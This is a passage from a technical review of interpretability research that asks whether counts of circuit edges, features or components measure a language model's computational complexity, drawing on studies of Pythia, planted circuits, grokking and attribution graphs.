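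Rank and the number of active components cannot be trained on directly, so Braun and colleagues used substitutes. For each input, their method estimates how much every component affects the output, keeps the top few, and trains these to reproduce the network's output by themselves. They tested it on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. In one, which stores five features in two dimensions, it recovered one component per feature. In another, which computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, it found a component for each function, and did so again when the neurons were spread over two layers.

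Braun and colleagues themselves set the average number of active components in the 100-function network, at 1.28. Each input had a 1% chance of being on, so the network needed one function on average. They chose a value slightly above 1 so that almost no batch of inputs would need more components than the setting allowed. For a language model, no one would know the right value in advance.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes a successor that does not need this setting. It splits each matrix into rank-1 subcomponents and trains small networks to predict how far one can ablate each subcomponent on a given input without changing the output. On the 100-function network, both methods found one component per function in the MLP's input weights. In the output weights, the earlier method had found 100 components, but the new one found a single rank-50 component, active on every input.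 The paper argues that the earlier result was wrong because of the fixed number of active components. Yet one or two small components per input score far better under the objective above than a rank-50 component that is always on. Choosing the shortest code alone would therefore have led to the answer that the later paper rejects, presumably because the 100 components fail when other combinations of them are switched off.

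The new method also has a setting, the strength of its penalty on how many subcomponents matter. The method assigned several subcomponents to one function when the penalty was too weak, and split the rank-50 component into about one piece per function when it was too strong.

Work since then has moved to language models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) also describes a related method that reconstructs gradients instead of weights. In the largest result, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices, and 9,972 remained in use after training. An average token needs 205 of these, with counts per layer ranging from 19 to 92, the highest being in the last layer. Specifying which 205 subcomponents a token needs takes about 1,440 bits.

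This description also leaves a residual. The model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94 when only the subcomponents marked as important for each token are active. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute. Measured as text prediction, though, the rise is only 0.33 bits per token. Naming the next token outright would take just 15.6 bits, so a 1,440-bit list is never worthwhile as a description of what the model outputs. The list is useful only as a description of the computation, so the bits we count for the residual should measure errors in the computation.

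The number of parts in this decomposition also did not depend on how many the team allowed. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the capacity from half to four times the original, the number of subcomponents in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different threshold). Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. Splitting off a subcomponent to serve one narrow context brings no advantage in this decomposition, because the subcomponent does harm when a random or adversarial ablation switches it on elsewhere. The team saw the same pattern in toy models and in a smaller language model. If it holds in larger models, $D$ in the formula can be measured instead of chosen.

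Bushnaq and colleagues' method looks for the shortest description of the weights that a token uses. They call this a proxy for their aim, which is a short description of the computation, including what the neurons' nonlinear functions do. They say that finding a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is remains an open problem.

### The length of a proof

Gross and colleagues (2024) evaluate explanations by turning them into proofs about a model's performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this method compact proofs. They describe a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach on a task. A proof is better if its guarantee is closer to the true accuracy and if checking it takes less computation.

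Running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. For a task with four input tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 64, that means checking about 16.8 million inputs. If an explanation shows that the answer depends only on comparing tokens two at a time, a proof might check the 4,096 possible pairs instead, but its guarantee would be weaker wherever the model does not follow the explanation exactly. Gross and colleagues found that explanations closer to what the model does led to shorter proofs and tighter guarantees.

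A "shorter" proof here is one that takes less computation. The instruction to try every input has a tiny description length, but it produces the longest proof. Proof length is therefore closer to Boolean circuit size, which measures the amount of work, than to Kolmogorov complexity. It also depends on people's understanding as well as on the mechanism, because a simple mechanism that no one has worked out gets a long proof. The length of the best known proof is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, just as the size of a circuit found by a search is an upper bound on the size of the smallest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly against their list of virtues, but note that no one yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, where superposition adds noise.

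### The code, the precision and the shared dictionary

The number of bits still depends on how the features are encoded. Dropping the order of the list shortened the GPT-2 code by about a fifth, and giving frequent features short names would shorten it further. Short names would also change which behaviours look simple, because a behaviour built from common features would take fewer bits than one built from the same number of rare features.

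The precision of each number matters as much. With 4 bits per number instead of 7, the SAE code falls to 1,210 bits and the direct code to 3,072, so the SAE's advantage shrinks from 3.8 times to 2.5. Ayonrinde and colleagues lower the precision until the error exceeds their tolerance, so they have to choose a tolerance instead. Using the same precision for all parts may not be right. Bushnaq and colleagues note that rounding a part's weights does a little damage every time the part is used, so frequently used parts need more bits. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a part used four times as often needs one extra bit per number. They use this argument to justify a penalty on frequently used subcomponents, though they say they chose the penalty's form largely by experiment.

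The hardest choice is how much of the dictionary to include in a circuit's description. Suppose an agreement circuit uses 200 features from the GPT-2 dictionary. Naming them takes at most 2,920 bits. Including their decoder vectors, at 7 bits per number, adds about 1.08 million bits. Either total is defensible. The first treats the dictionary as already available, and the second treats the features as part of what the model had to learn for agreement. If another behaviour uses 150 of the same features and the bits for their vectors are split equally between the two, the agreement circuit's description becomes about 400,000 bits shorter, although the circuit hasn't changed. If we instead count all the shared bits toward whichever behaviour we describe first, the second looks simpler, so the comparison depends on the order.

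## Can counts be compared between models?

Dividing a dictionary's complexity between two behaviours is already a problem within one model. When two models perform the same behaviour, one may also have a larger circuit simply because it has more components to spread the computation across.

### The same algorithm with different counts

Tigges and colleagues studied how circuits change with training and model size in the Pythia models, an open family that shares a design and training data and has 154 saved checkpoints from each training run. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched for circuits on four tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. They counted the attention heads and MLPs in the smallest circuit that reached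 80% of the model's performance.

Larger models tended to have circuits with more nodes. The correlation between model size and node count, averaged over checkpoints, was 0.72 for both indirect objects and agreement, 0.9 for the year task and 0.6 for pronouns.

The team also worked out how the models identify indirect objects. Some heads detect which name occurs twice, and others use this to steer a third group away from the repeated name. The third group copies the remaining name to the output, while further heads lower the score of the repeated one. For each step, the team measured the share of the effect that ran through heads of the expected kind. It was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The share stayed level once the circuit had formed, although individual heads joined and left it. In Pythia-160m, one head began copying names after 4 billion training tokens and stopped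 at 30 billion, when other heads took over.

The number of nodes was less steady. It was stable for some models and tasks but fluctuated considerably for others, with no clear pattern. This is a problem for using the count as a measure of complexity, because the count changed while the algorithm stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues suggest that more heads perform the same role in larger models. If a small model uses two heads for each of three steps and a large one uses five, the circuits have 6 and 15 nodes, but the second algorithm is no more complex. Dividing by model size might correct for this, but not for fluctuations during training, when the model's size doesn't change.

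"The same algorithm" seems to be a coarse description, because Pythia-160m's circuit lacks one type of head that the other models use, and the three scores could miss finer changes. If so, the count depends on details of the implementation that the description leaves out.

The evidence for growth with model size is weaker than the evidence for fluctuation. The Pythia family has only six sizes in this range, and a correlation of 0.72 across six points arises by chance about one time in ten. On the indirect-object task, the smallest circuits belong to Pythia-70m, which never learns the task. The averages also include early checkpoints, where models do the tasks badly and the circuits mean little. The search also stopped at 5% of each model's edges, so if a small model needed more than that, its count would be too low.

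### Edges and shares rank the models differently

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives edge counts for five Pythia models on a copying task. The prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. ACDC finds each circuit by removing edges whose removal changes the model's output by less than a threshold. The table averages 15 circuits per model, and the last column uses the formula for the bits needed to name a circuit.

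| Model | Edges in the model | Edges in the circuit | Share of edges | Accuracy kept | Bits to name the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 409 | 30.9% | 84% | 1,200 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 1,407 | 12.3% | 96% | 6,200 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 3,581 | 4.4% | 98% | 21,100 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 915 | 9.1% | 94% | 4,400 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2,277 | 2.8% | 90% | 14,900 |

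The circuit's share of the model's edges falls from 29–32% in Pythia-70m to 2.5–3.2% in Pythia-1.4b, depending on the words in the prompts, while the number of edges in the circuit rises more than fivefold. The two measures agree on which model has the smaller circuit in only two of the ten possible pairs of models. Since nearly every unit can send to every later one, a model's total number of edges grows roughly with the square of its number of units, so a circuit can gain thousands of edges while its share shrinks.

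Circuit size doesn't always increase with parameter count either. Pythia-1b has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410m but a third as many attention heads, so its graph is an eighth of the size and its circuit about a quarter.

Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b allow a cleaner comparison. They have the same number of layers and heads, so their graphs are the same size and the count and the share must agree. They differ in width, since the residual stream has 1,024 entries in one and 2,048 in the other. The study also covers subject-verb agreement, and there the order of the two models reverses:

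| Task | Model | ACDC threshold | Edges in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Pythia-410m | 0.00025 | 3,581 |
| Copying | Pythia-1.4b | 0.00063 | 2,277 |
| Agreement | Pythia-410m | 0.00158 | 133 |
| Agreement | Pythia-1.4b | 0.00063 | 386 |

In both tasks, the model with the stricter (lower) threshold has the larger circuit, so the thresholds may well explain the reversal. The team chose one threshold per model and task, after filtering the candidates by quality and by an expected range of circuit sizes for each model. This is fair for comparing circuits for different words within one model, which was their purpose. But it seriously weakens comparisons between models, because the expected sizes helped to determine the measured ones.

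The choice of threshold has a large effect on edge counts. In one set of copying circuits for Pythia-1.4b, the chosen threshold gave 2,097 edges, the next stricter one 3,770 and the next looser one 1,197. Depending on the threshold, the model's count could therefore be lower than Pythia-160m's (1,396) or higher than Pythia-410m's (3,444).

The search method can also change the gap between models. When the team ranked edges with EAP-IG, a circuit that kept half of the model's accuracy needed about 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC's in Pythia-70m and five times as many in Pythia-1.4b. The larger model's circuit was therefore about 18 times the size of the smaller one's with EAP-IG, but 6 times with ACDC. Tigges and colleagues also used EAP-IG, so some of the growth they found may come from EAP-IG doing worse on larger models.

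Even the rule for testing a circuit can favour large models. Some studies keep all of a unit's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them. The team tried this on the edges shared by the circuits for every set of words. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and by 85 in Pythia-1.4b, so a small circuit in a large model can look far more complete than it is.

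### How much do the words in the prompts matter?

Changing only the words affected circuit size less than changing the threshold did. When words were sorted into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, copying circuits in the four larger models had more edges for the rarest band than for the most common one. The difference was 27% in Pythia-1.4b (2,567 edges against 2,024). No difference between bands remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Agreement circuits showed no consistent pattern, and in Pythia-160m they averaged 92 edges for rarer subjects and 109 for more common ones.

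Circuits found with words from one band also work on the other bands. Most of the edges found for only one band did not recur when the team repeated the search with new words from that band. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three repeats, but circuit size varied by just 1–6%. Circuit size is therefore much more reproducible than the set of edges, at least with a fixed model and threshold.

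Pooling circuits from several models can also create correlations that do not appear within any single model. Across all five models, a circuit's share of the model's edges had a correlation of 0.96 with the fraction of the circuit's edges that were common to every set of words, but the average correlation within single models was 0.01. A study that pools models of different sizes could therefore find that circuit size tracks some property only because both depend on the model.

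### What does a share of edges hold fixed?

Dividing a circuit's edge count by the total number of edges in the graph corrects for the size of the graph, if the graphs are drawn the same way. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m both have 12 layers of 12 heads, but the graph for GPT-2 small usually has about 32,500 edges, while the one for Pythia-160m in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* has 11,467. Most of the difference comes from how edges are counted. A head uses its input in three ways, two for deciding where to attend and one for what to copy, and the GPT-2 small total counts a separate edge for each.

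Models with similar numbers of parameters can also have very different graphs. *Query Circuits* (2025) counts 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, about 39 times as many as in Pythia-1b. Counting one input per head would reduce this to about 132,000. That is still 13 times as many as in Pythia-1b, because Llama has 32 heads in each layer and Pythia-1b has 8. A circuit with 1.3% of the edges has about 5,000 edges in the Llama model and 130 in Pythia-1b.

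Comparing circuits that contain the same share of each model's edges also doesn't control for faithfulness. Rai and colleagues searched for indirect-object circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges, using the older attribution method without averaged gradients. They tested each circuit on the kind of sentence used to find it. Faithfulness was 0.40 for a version of the task with letters and −0.85 for sentences with three people.

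### Matching faithfulness, performance or pretraining loss

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), on how models represent whether something is alive, uses the same 85% faithfulness target for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-2 small. The search tries fixed sizes from 30 to 300 edges and then 20 larger sizes, each a constant multiple of the one before. This takes much less computation than testing every size, but it rounds each circuit's size up to the next one on the list, so small differences between models can disappear or look larger than they are.

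A more basic limitation is that faithfulness is measured relative to each model's own performance. On the copying task, Pythia-70m gets 49% of answers right, so a circuit that keeps 84% of its accuracy gets only 42% right. The Pythia-1.4b circuit keeps a similar share, 90%, and gets 88% right. Matching circuits on faithfulness would treat these two as comparable, although the second does the task far better.

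We could instead require both circuits to reach the same accuracy or loss on the task. This holds the skill fixed, but no circuit in Pythia-70m is likely to get 88% right when the whole model gets 49%. Among models that can reach the target, a low target favours the stronger model. Suppose one model prefers the right answer by a logit gap of 3 and another by 6. To reach a gap of 2.4, a circuit has to reproduce 80% of the first model's preference but only 40% of the second's. The second circuit may be smaller because it leaves out more of what its model does.

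A model that predicts text badly might have small circuits because it has learned cruder versions of every behaviour. To control for this, Gao and colleagues matched pretraining loss as well as task loss when they compared weight-sparse and dense models. Matching pretraining loss alone isn't enough, because two models with the same average loss can be good at different things. Loss per token is also hard to compare when models split text into different tokens. And within a family such as Pythia, where larger models generally predict better, matching pretraining loss would mean comparing a fully trained small model with a large one stopped early in training.

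### Do bits give a common scale?

Measuring a circuit by the number of bits needed to specify its edges takes the size of the graph into account without dividing by it. Each edge takes about 2.9 bits to specify in Pythia-70m and 6.6 in Pythia-1.4b. Bits rank the five copying circuits in the same order as edge counts do, but they widen the gap between these two models from under 6-fold to nearly 13-fold. The share of the graph's edges that are in the circuit ranks the two models in the opposite order, so bits are not a compromise between the count and the share.

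Measuring circuits in bits means describing each one with the same code, in this case a list of edges from a graph that the sender and receiver already have. The list omits the vectors that the edges carry, which have 512 numbers in Pythia-70m and 2,048 in Pythia-1.4b. The totals in the table also leave out corrections for each circuit's mistakes.

### One dictionary for two models

Separately trained dictionaries can split the same concept differently, so their feature counts are hard to compare. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for two models, usually a base model and its fine-tuned version. It reads both models' activations on the same token and computes a single list of feature strengths $f_j$. Each feature then has one vector for each model:

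$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$$

Because the two models share feature strengths, the active feature count on a token is the same for both. The only difference we can count is the number of features whose vector is close to zero in one model. A feature with a zero vector in the base model looks like something that fine-tuning added.

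*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that the count of features found only in the chat model can be badly wrong. Crosscoders often use an L1 penalty, which grows with the strength of each active feature and the length of its vectors. If a feature matters a great deal in the chat model and only a little in the base model, a short base vector may reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty, in which case training sets the vector to zero. The feature then counts as new, although the base model has it too. A feature can also look new when the base model represents the same information through a combination of other features. Most of the "chat-only" features in the L1 crosscoder had one of these problems. The paper compares it with a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active features instead.

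A limit on active features can cause the opposite error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that a base model and a narrowly fine-tuned version of it share most of their structure. Shared features therefore take most of the limited slots, and training rarely selects the features specific to fine-tuning. The method reserves part of the dictionary for shared features, adds a loss on the difference between the two models' activations, and uses pairs of contrasting texts. This should make real changes easier to find, but it also makes the number of model-specific features depend partly on how the researchers divide the dictionary.

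The number of new features is also a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. According to *Delta-Crosscoder*, fine-tuning can cause small shifts in activations that have disproportionately large effects on behaviour. A model with three new features could therefore have changed more in its behaviour than one with thirty.

### Comparing tasks within each model

A safer comparison is to rank the same tasks inside each model and then check whether the ranking holds across models. Within one model, the graph is the same for both tasks, so edge counts, shares and bits for naming the circuit all give the same order. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, agreement takes fewer edges than copying in all five models:

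| Model | Agreement edges | Copying edges | Ratio | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30 | 409 | 14 | Looser for agreement |
| Pythia-160m | 99 | 1,407 | 14 | Looser for agreement |
| Pythia-410m | 133 | 3,581 | 27 | Looser for agreement |
| Pythia-1b | 151 | 915 | 6 | Equal |
| Pythia-1.4b | 386 | 2,277 | 6 | Equal |

The order is the same in all five models, but the ratio varies more than fourfold. In the two models where both searches used the same threshold, the ratio is about 6, even though one graph has eight times as many edges as the other. Two models are too few to show that the ratio is stable, and an equal threshold doesn't guarantee equal faithfulness. Repeating the comparison in all five models at matched faithfulness would be a better test.

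## Do the counts track anything known independently to be complex?

The circuit for subject-verb agreement had fewer edges than the circuit for copying in all five Pythia models. This doesn't show that agreement is simpler, because we have no other evidence about which behaviour is simpler. The closest we have to an independent check is to measure circuit size in a network whose mechanism someone designed in advance.

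### Networks with planted circuits

In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do, so the program determines which units the network needs. Edge Pruning exactly recovered the circuits of two tiny transformers built this way, so in those two cases the measured size equalled the true size.

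This is an easy test, because a search has few ways to go wrong on a Tracr network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of such a network's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. They therefore trained new transformers to carry out the same programs in a more natural way. Suppose a program computes a total and compares it with a threshold, and one attention head is supposed to hold the total. If we replace that head's activation with its activation on another input, the network's answer should change exactly as the program's answer would if we replaced its total with the total for that other input. Training rewards the network for matching the program in this way.

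An earlier form of this training only required a network to give the right answers and pass the test, so units outside the planted circuit could still contribute to the output. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the answer when they swap the activation of an outside unit. Their benchmark has 86 of these networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for identifying indirect objects. The 16 main networks passed both kinds of test on every validation example.

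Even a planted circuit's measured size depends on the type of ablation. Under mean ablation, only the planted units affected the answers, but under zero ablation some other units did too. Gupta and colleagues say that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation may be unreliable, as many researchers already think.

The published tests on these networks measure whether a method finds the right edges, not the right number of edges. The usual score is the edge AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the 16 main networks, ACDC did clearly better than a method that learns a mask over nodes, and about as well as EAP-IG.

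Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, extended the benchmark and set aside 16 networks for testing. Their true circuits have between 2 and 66 edges, with a median of 18. The best configuration, chosen on other networks, had a median edge AUROC of 0.946. Even a score this high allows large errors in size. In a graph with 262 edges, the median for these networks, and a true circuit of 18, an AUROC of 0.946 means that an average true edge ranks below about 13 of the 244 edges outside the circuit. Going down the ranking until every true edge is included would therefore return at least 32 edges, nearly twice the true size. This is a rough illustration, because the medians come from different networks and the benchmark merges some edges before scoring.

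An error of that size would matter when comparing circuits of 15 and 25 edges, but probably not when comparing circuits of 2 and 66. A direct test would plot recovered size against true size for all 16 networks at a fixed level of faithfulness. If the points lay close to a line, the count would be a usable measure even if it were always too high.

Part of the difficulty is that edges interact, so scoring them one at a time can mislead. Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two edges as

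$$I = \Delta_{ab} - (\Delta_a + \Delta_b)$$

where $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$ are the changes in the task score when we replace the signal on edge $a$ or on edge $b$ with the one from a corrupted prompt, and $\Delta_{ab}$ is the change when we replace both. The interaction is large for redundant edges, such as those in Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit, although each scores close to zero alone. Their method trains a graph neural network, which lets each edge's score depend on the edges around it, on networks with known circuits. Cutting off this exchange of information lowered the median AUROC only from 0.946 to 0.926, so interactions may explain just a small part of the remaining error.

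The benchmark also shows that different programs can have equal counts. Tan and colleagues dropped 48 of the model-task pairs because, in the form used for scoring, their circuits were identical to those of eight other pairs. Pairs that share a circuit have the same number of heads, MLPs and edges, even if their programs differ in length. A size measured in these units therefore reflects how information moves between the parts more than what each part does with it.

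### When a network stops memorising

Planted circuits come from tasks that differ in complexity, whereas in grokking the solution changes while the task stays the same. A small network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, starts to get new examples right.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla studied this question in *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023). They trained a network with one hidden layer on 1,000 examples. Each input had 40 bits, and the right answer was the parity of three of them, which the network had to identify. There are 9,880 ways to choose three bits out of 40, so specifying the correct rule takes about 13 bits of information, while memorising the 1,000 answers takes 1,000. We therefore know without looking inside the network that the parity rule is the simpler solution.

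The number of neurons determining the network's predictions fell, as these figures predict. A dense subnetwork dominated the predictions before the change, and a sparse one did afterwards. The sparse one was a small set of neurons whose weights had grown rapidly while the weights of the others slowly shrank. This is good evidence that a count can track description length when one network moves between two solutions to the same task. It is weaker evidence about comparisons between tasks, because memorising 1,000 random-looking answers needed many neurons and the rule needed very few, and few pairs of real behaviours differ that much.

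Varma, Shah and colleagues offered a different account in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. Training with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, favours the more efficient circuit. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so its efficiency falls as the training set grows, while the efficiency of a circuit that implements a general rule stays about the same. Above some critical number of examples, the general circuit is more efficient, so training favours it.

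This account predicted that networks that had already learned the general rule would go back to memorising if they were trained further on fewer examples than the critical number. Experiments confirmed this, and the networks' accuracy on new examples fell. The result supports a link between simplicity and the size of the weights, as in Jacot's and Musat's theorems, but does not directly support a link between simplicity and the number of parts. A circuit of 50 neurons with small weights can be more efficient in this sense than a circuit of 10 neurons with large ones.

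Mastering a task doesn't always make a network's activity sparser. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, trained a small transformer from scratch on facts that follow artificial logical rules. During training, the activity in its last hidden state, the vector from which the model predicts the next token, first became concentrated in fewer entries. It then spread out again as the model mastered the training data, but stayed more concentrated on unfamiliar inputs. They also derive this two-phase pattern in a simplified mathematical model. Sparse activity here was a sign that the model hadn't yet mastered the input, whereas in the parity experiment it was a sign that the network had found the rule. The results don't contradict each other, because the parity experiment counted neurons that determine the answer and this one counted large entries of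 a vector, but they show that we need to specify what is sparse before reading sparsity as a sign of a simple solution.

### The local learning coefficient

Another estimate of a network's complexity doesn't involve counting parts. It measures how precisely training has to set the weights. Imagine changing all the weights slightly and at random. If many changes leave the loss almost the same, then a rough description of the weights is enough, and in that sense the solution is simple. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum. For small $\epsilon$, and ignoring a slowly varying factor,

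$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the tolerated loss divides the volume of weights within that tolerance by $2^\lambda$, so specifying the weights precisely enough takes $\lambda$ more bits. A lower $\lambda$ means a flatter and simpler solution.

Nobody can compute this volume for a large network, so Lau, Furman and colleagues proposed an estimate in work that first appeared in 2023. Their procedure lets the weights wander at random near the solution $w^*$, with a pull back towards it, and measures how far the average loss rises:

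$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\Bigr)$$

where $n$ is the number of data points. With a million data points, an average rise of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72.

The coefficient $\lambda$ and a node count can disagree. Suppose a network computes a weighted sum of 512 inputs using linear neurons that all feed one output. The data determine the sum's 512 weights, so $\lambda$ is 512 / 2 = 256. Splitting the computation across ten neurons instead of one raises the node count from 1 to 10 but leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, because the loss depends only on the neurons' combined contribution. Real neurons are not linear, so computations can't be split among them quite so freely, but the example suggests why $\lambda$ could be less sensitive to duplicated parts. That would be useful for comparing models of different sizes, where circuits can grow although the algorithm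 seems to stay the same.

The coefficient also doesn't require choosing a unit or a faithfulness target. However, it depends on the settings of the random search, and it normally describes the whole network on all its data. Comparing it with a circuit for one behaviour would mean restricting the data to that behaviour, and the result would then depend on the prompts, as circuit size does. A good test would be to measure the coefficient and the circuit's node count at every checkpoint of a grokking run. If the node count fell while the coefficient stayed level, the network would probably be using fewer parts for a solution that was no simpler. If both fell, we would have much more reason to trust the count where we can't work out the shortest rule by hand.

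### Do more complex texts activate more features?

For language models, researchers use complexity ratings instead of known programs. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) had a language model rate 250,000 passages from 0 to 10 on six qualities, including vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum, to predict the combined rating from a model's activation on the last token of each passage.

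The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ratings for Pythia-70M, which accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation rose from 0.77 in layer 4 to 0.81 in layer 22 and then fell slightly. On Pythia-70M, a small neural network did only slightly better than the probe (0.74), and a method based on decision trees did slightly worse (0.71). This suggests that the model represents something close to rated complexity in a simple form.

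These correlations concern the probe and not the number of active features. The team built an SAE in which the probe's prediction $c$ sets the number of features that may be active:

$$k = 20 + \frac{300}{1+e^{-0.6\,(c-5)}}$$

A passage with a predicted complexity score of 3.18 gets 95 features, and one with a score of 9.19 gets 298. More complex texts activate more features because the formula sets the number of features from the predicted score, so it would be circular to cite this as evidence that L0 measures complexity.

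Two of the team's results are less circular. At the same average number of active features, their SAE reconstructed activations better than seven other designs, which would be surprising if the extra features were going to texts that didn't need them. But the designs also differ in how they are trained, so the gain may have another cause. Giving texts random values of $k$ from the same range would help to separate the two explanations. The other result is a single example, in which one passage used only 242 of the 298 features it was allowed, while another used all 294 of its allowed features. The number of features that a text uses when the limit is generous might be a more independent measure.

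Evidence from difficulty points the other way. Jin and colleagues measured how much of the last hidden state's activity sits in its largest entries:

$$S_{\text{Top-}k}(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}_k} h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_k$ is the set of the largest $k$% of entries. If a vector has ten entries, one equal to 3 and nine equal to 1, its top-10% score is 9 / 18 = 0.5. If all ten are equal, the score is 0.1.

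Harder inputs gave more concentrated vectors. On 500 maths problems with five levels of difficulty, the absolute correlation between difficulty and concentration in Qwen2.5-7B was above 0.89 for each of three measures. Concentration also rose when multiple-choice questions had five or ten extra wrong options, when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned, and when the context grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Adding options is the best controlled of these comparisons because the question stays the same.

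The relationship is much noisier for individual problems. On 10,000 problems with finer ratings, the team reports p-values below $10^{-117}$, but with that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 would produce such a p-value while explaining only 5% of the variation. The effect is also strongest in the final layer and weak in the middle layers.

Jin and colleagues measured raw entries of the residual stream, which need not represent anything individually, so their results don't show how many SAE features a hard problem activates. The results are still evidence against the assumption that a model uses more of its capacity on harder inputs. Jin and colleagues explain them by proposing that models develop rich representations of familiar material and fall back on concentrated ones elsewhere. If the same holds for features, a low L0 could mean either that a text is simple or that the model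 understands little of it.

### Predicting errors from attribution graphs

Zhao and colleagues' classifier of reasoning steps offers another outside check, because whether a step is correct doesn't depend on its graph. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct work through problems in writing, computed statistics of the graph for each step, and used them to predict whether the step was correct. On arithmetic, the classifier had an AUROC of 92.5 (100 is perfect), compared with 76.5 for the best rival method. It reached 75.9 on Boolean expressions and 70.2 on word problems.

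Despite these scores, the classifier raises many false alarms. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and to catch 95% of them it also flagged 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would catch about 114 errors and raise nearly 3,700 false alarms.

The counts are only some of the classifier's inputs, and Zhao and colleagues did not test them alone. In the closest experiment, they removed a group of inputs containing the node counts, the probability of the top answer and the spread of the model's predictions, and the arithmetic AUROC fell from 92.5 to 89.6. That fall doesn't measure what the counts contribute, because the group included measures of confidence. The classifier also still had a histogram of active features in each layer, which adds up to a total feature count.

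The total number of active features may mostly measure the length of the text. The transcoders keep the 128 strongest features at each token in each of the model's 32 layers, so every token contributes up to 4,096 active features, however hard the reasoning is. The total differed significantly between correct and incorrect steps on all three datasets, but the difference could come from how much text preceded them. The number of features left after pruning depends less directly on text length.

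Classifiers trained on graphs from one kind of problem mostly failed on other kinds. One trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of 57.0 on word problems, and one trained on Boolean expressions had 44.4, which is worse than guessing. If a larger graph simply meant a more complex and therefore more error-prone step, the classifiers should have worked across kinds of problem. Training on all three kinds together restored performance, so the graphs contain useful information, but its meaning depends on the kind of problem.

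Individual errors also don't seem to involve a very different number of parts from correct answers. Asked to evaluate (7 * ((5 + 9) + 7)), the model multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. When Zhao and colleagues set one highly active feature linked to multiplication to zero, the model got the right answer. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These errors depended on which features were active and how strongly, which a count doesn't measure.

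### Denser graphs behind correct answers

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent difference in the shape of the graphs. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers a question using documents that a system fetches for it. For each of three sets of questions that need facts from several passages, they compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each node in their graphs is a token position at a layer, rather than a single feature, and sums all the feature effects there.

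On all three sets, the graphs for correct answers were denser, with longer paths and more connections per node, and a single node was less likely to dominate them. Correct answers also relied more on the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while incorrect ones relied more on the early layers. Qwen-3 8B showed similar differences. A detector trained on graph structure was about 11.5% more accurate on average than asking the model whether its own answer was right.

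A denser graph isn't necessarily a larger one. Density is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges,

$$\text{density} = \frac{|E|}{|V|\,(|V|-1)}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of nodes. A graph with 100 nodes and 990 edges has a density of 0.1. A graph with 200 nodes and 1,990 edges has nearly the same number of connections per node and twice the edges, but a density of only 0.05. None of the team's six measures is a count of nodes or edges, so the study doesn't show that correct answers have larger circuits.

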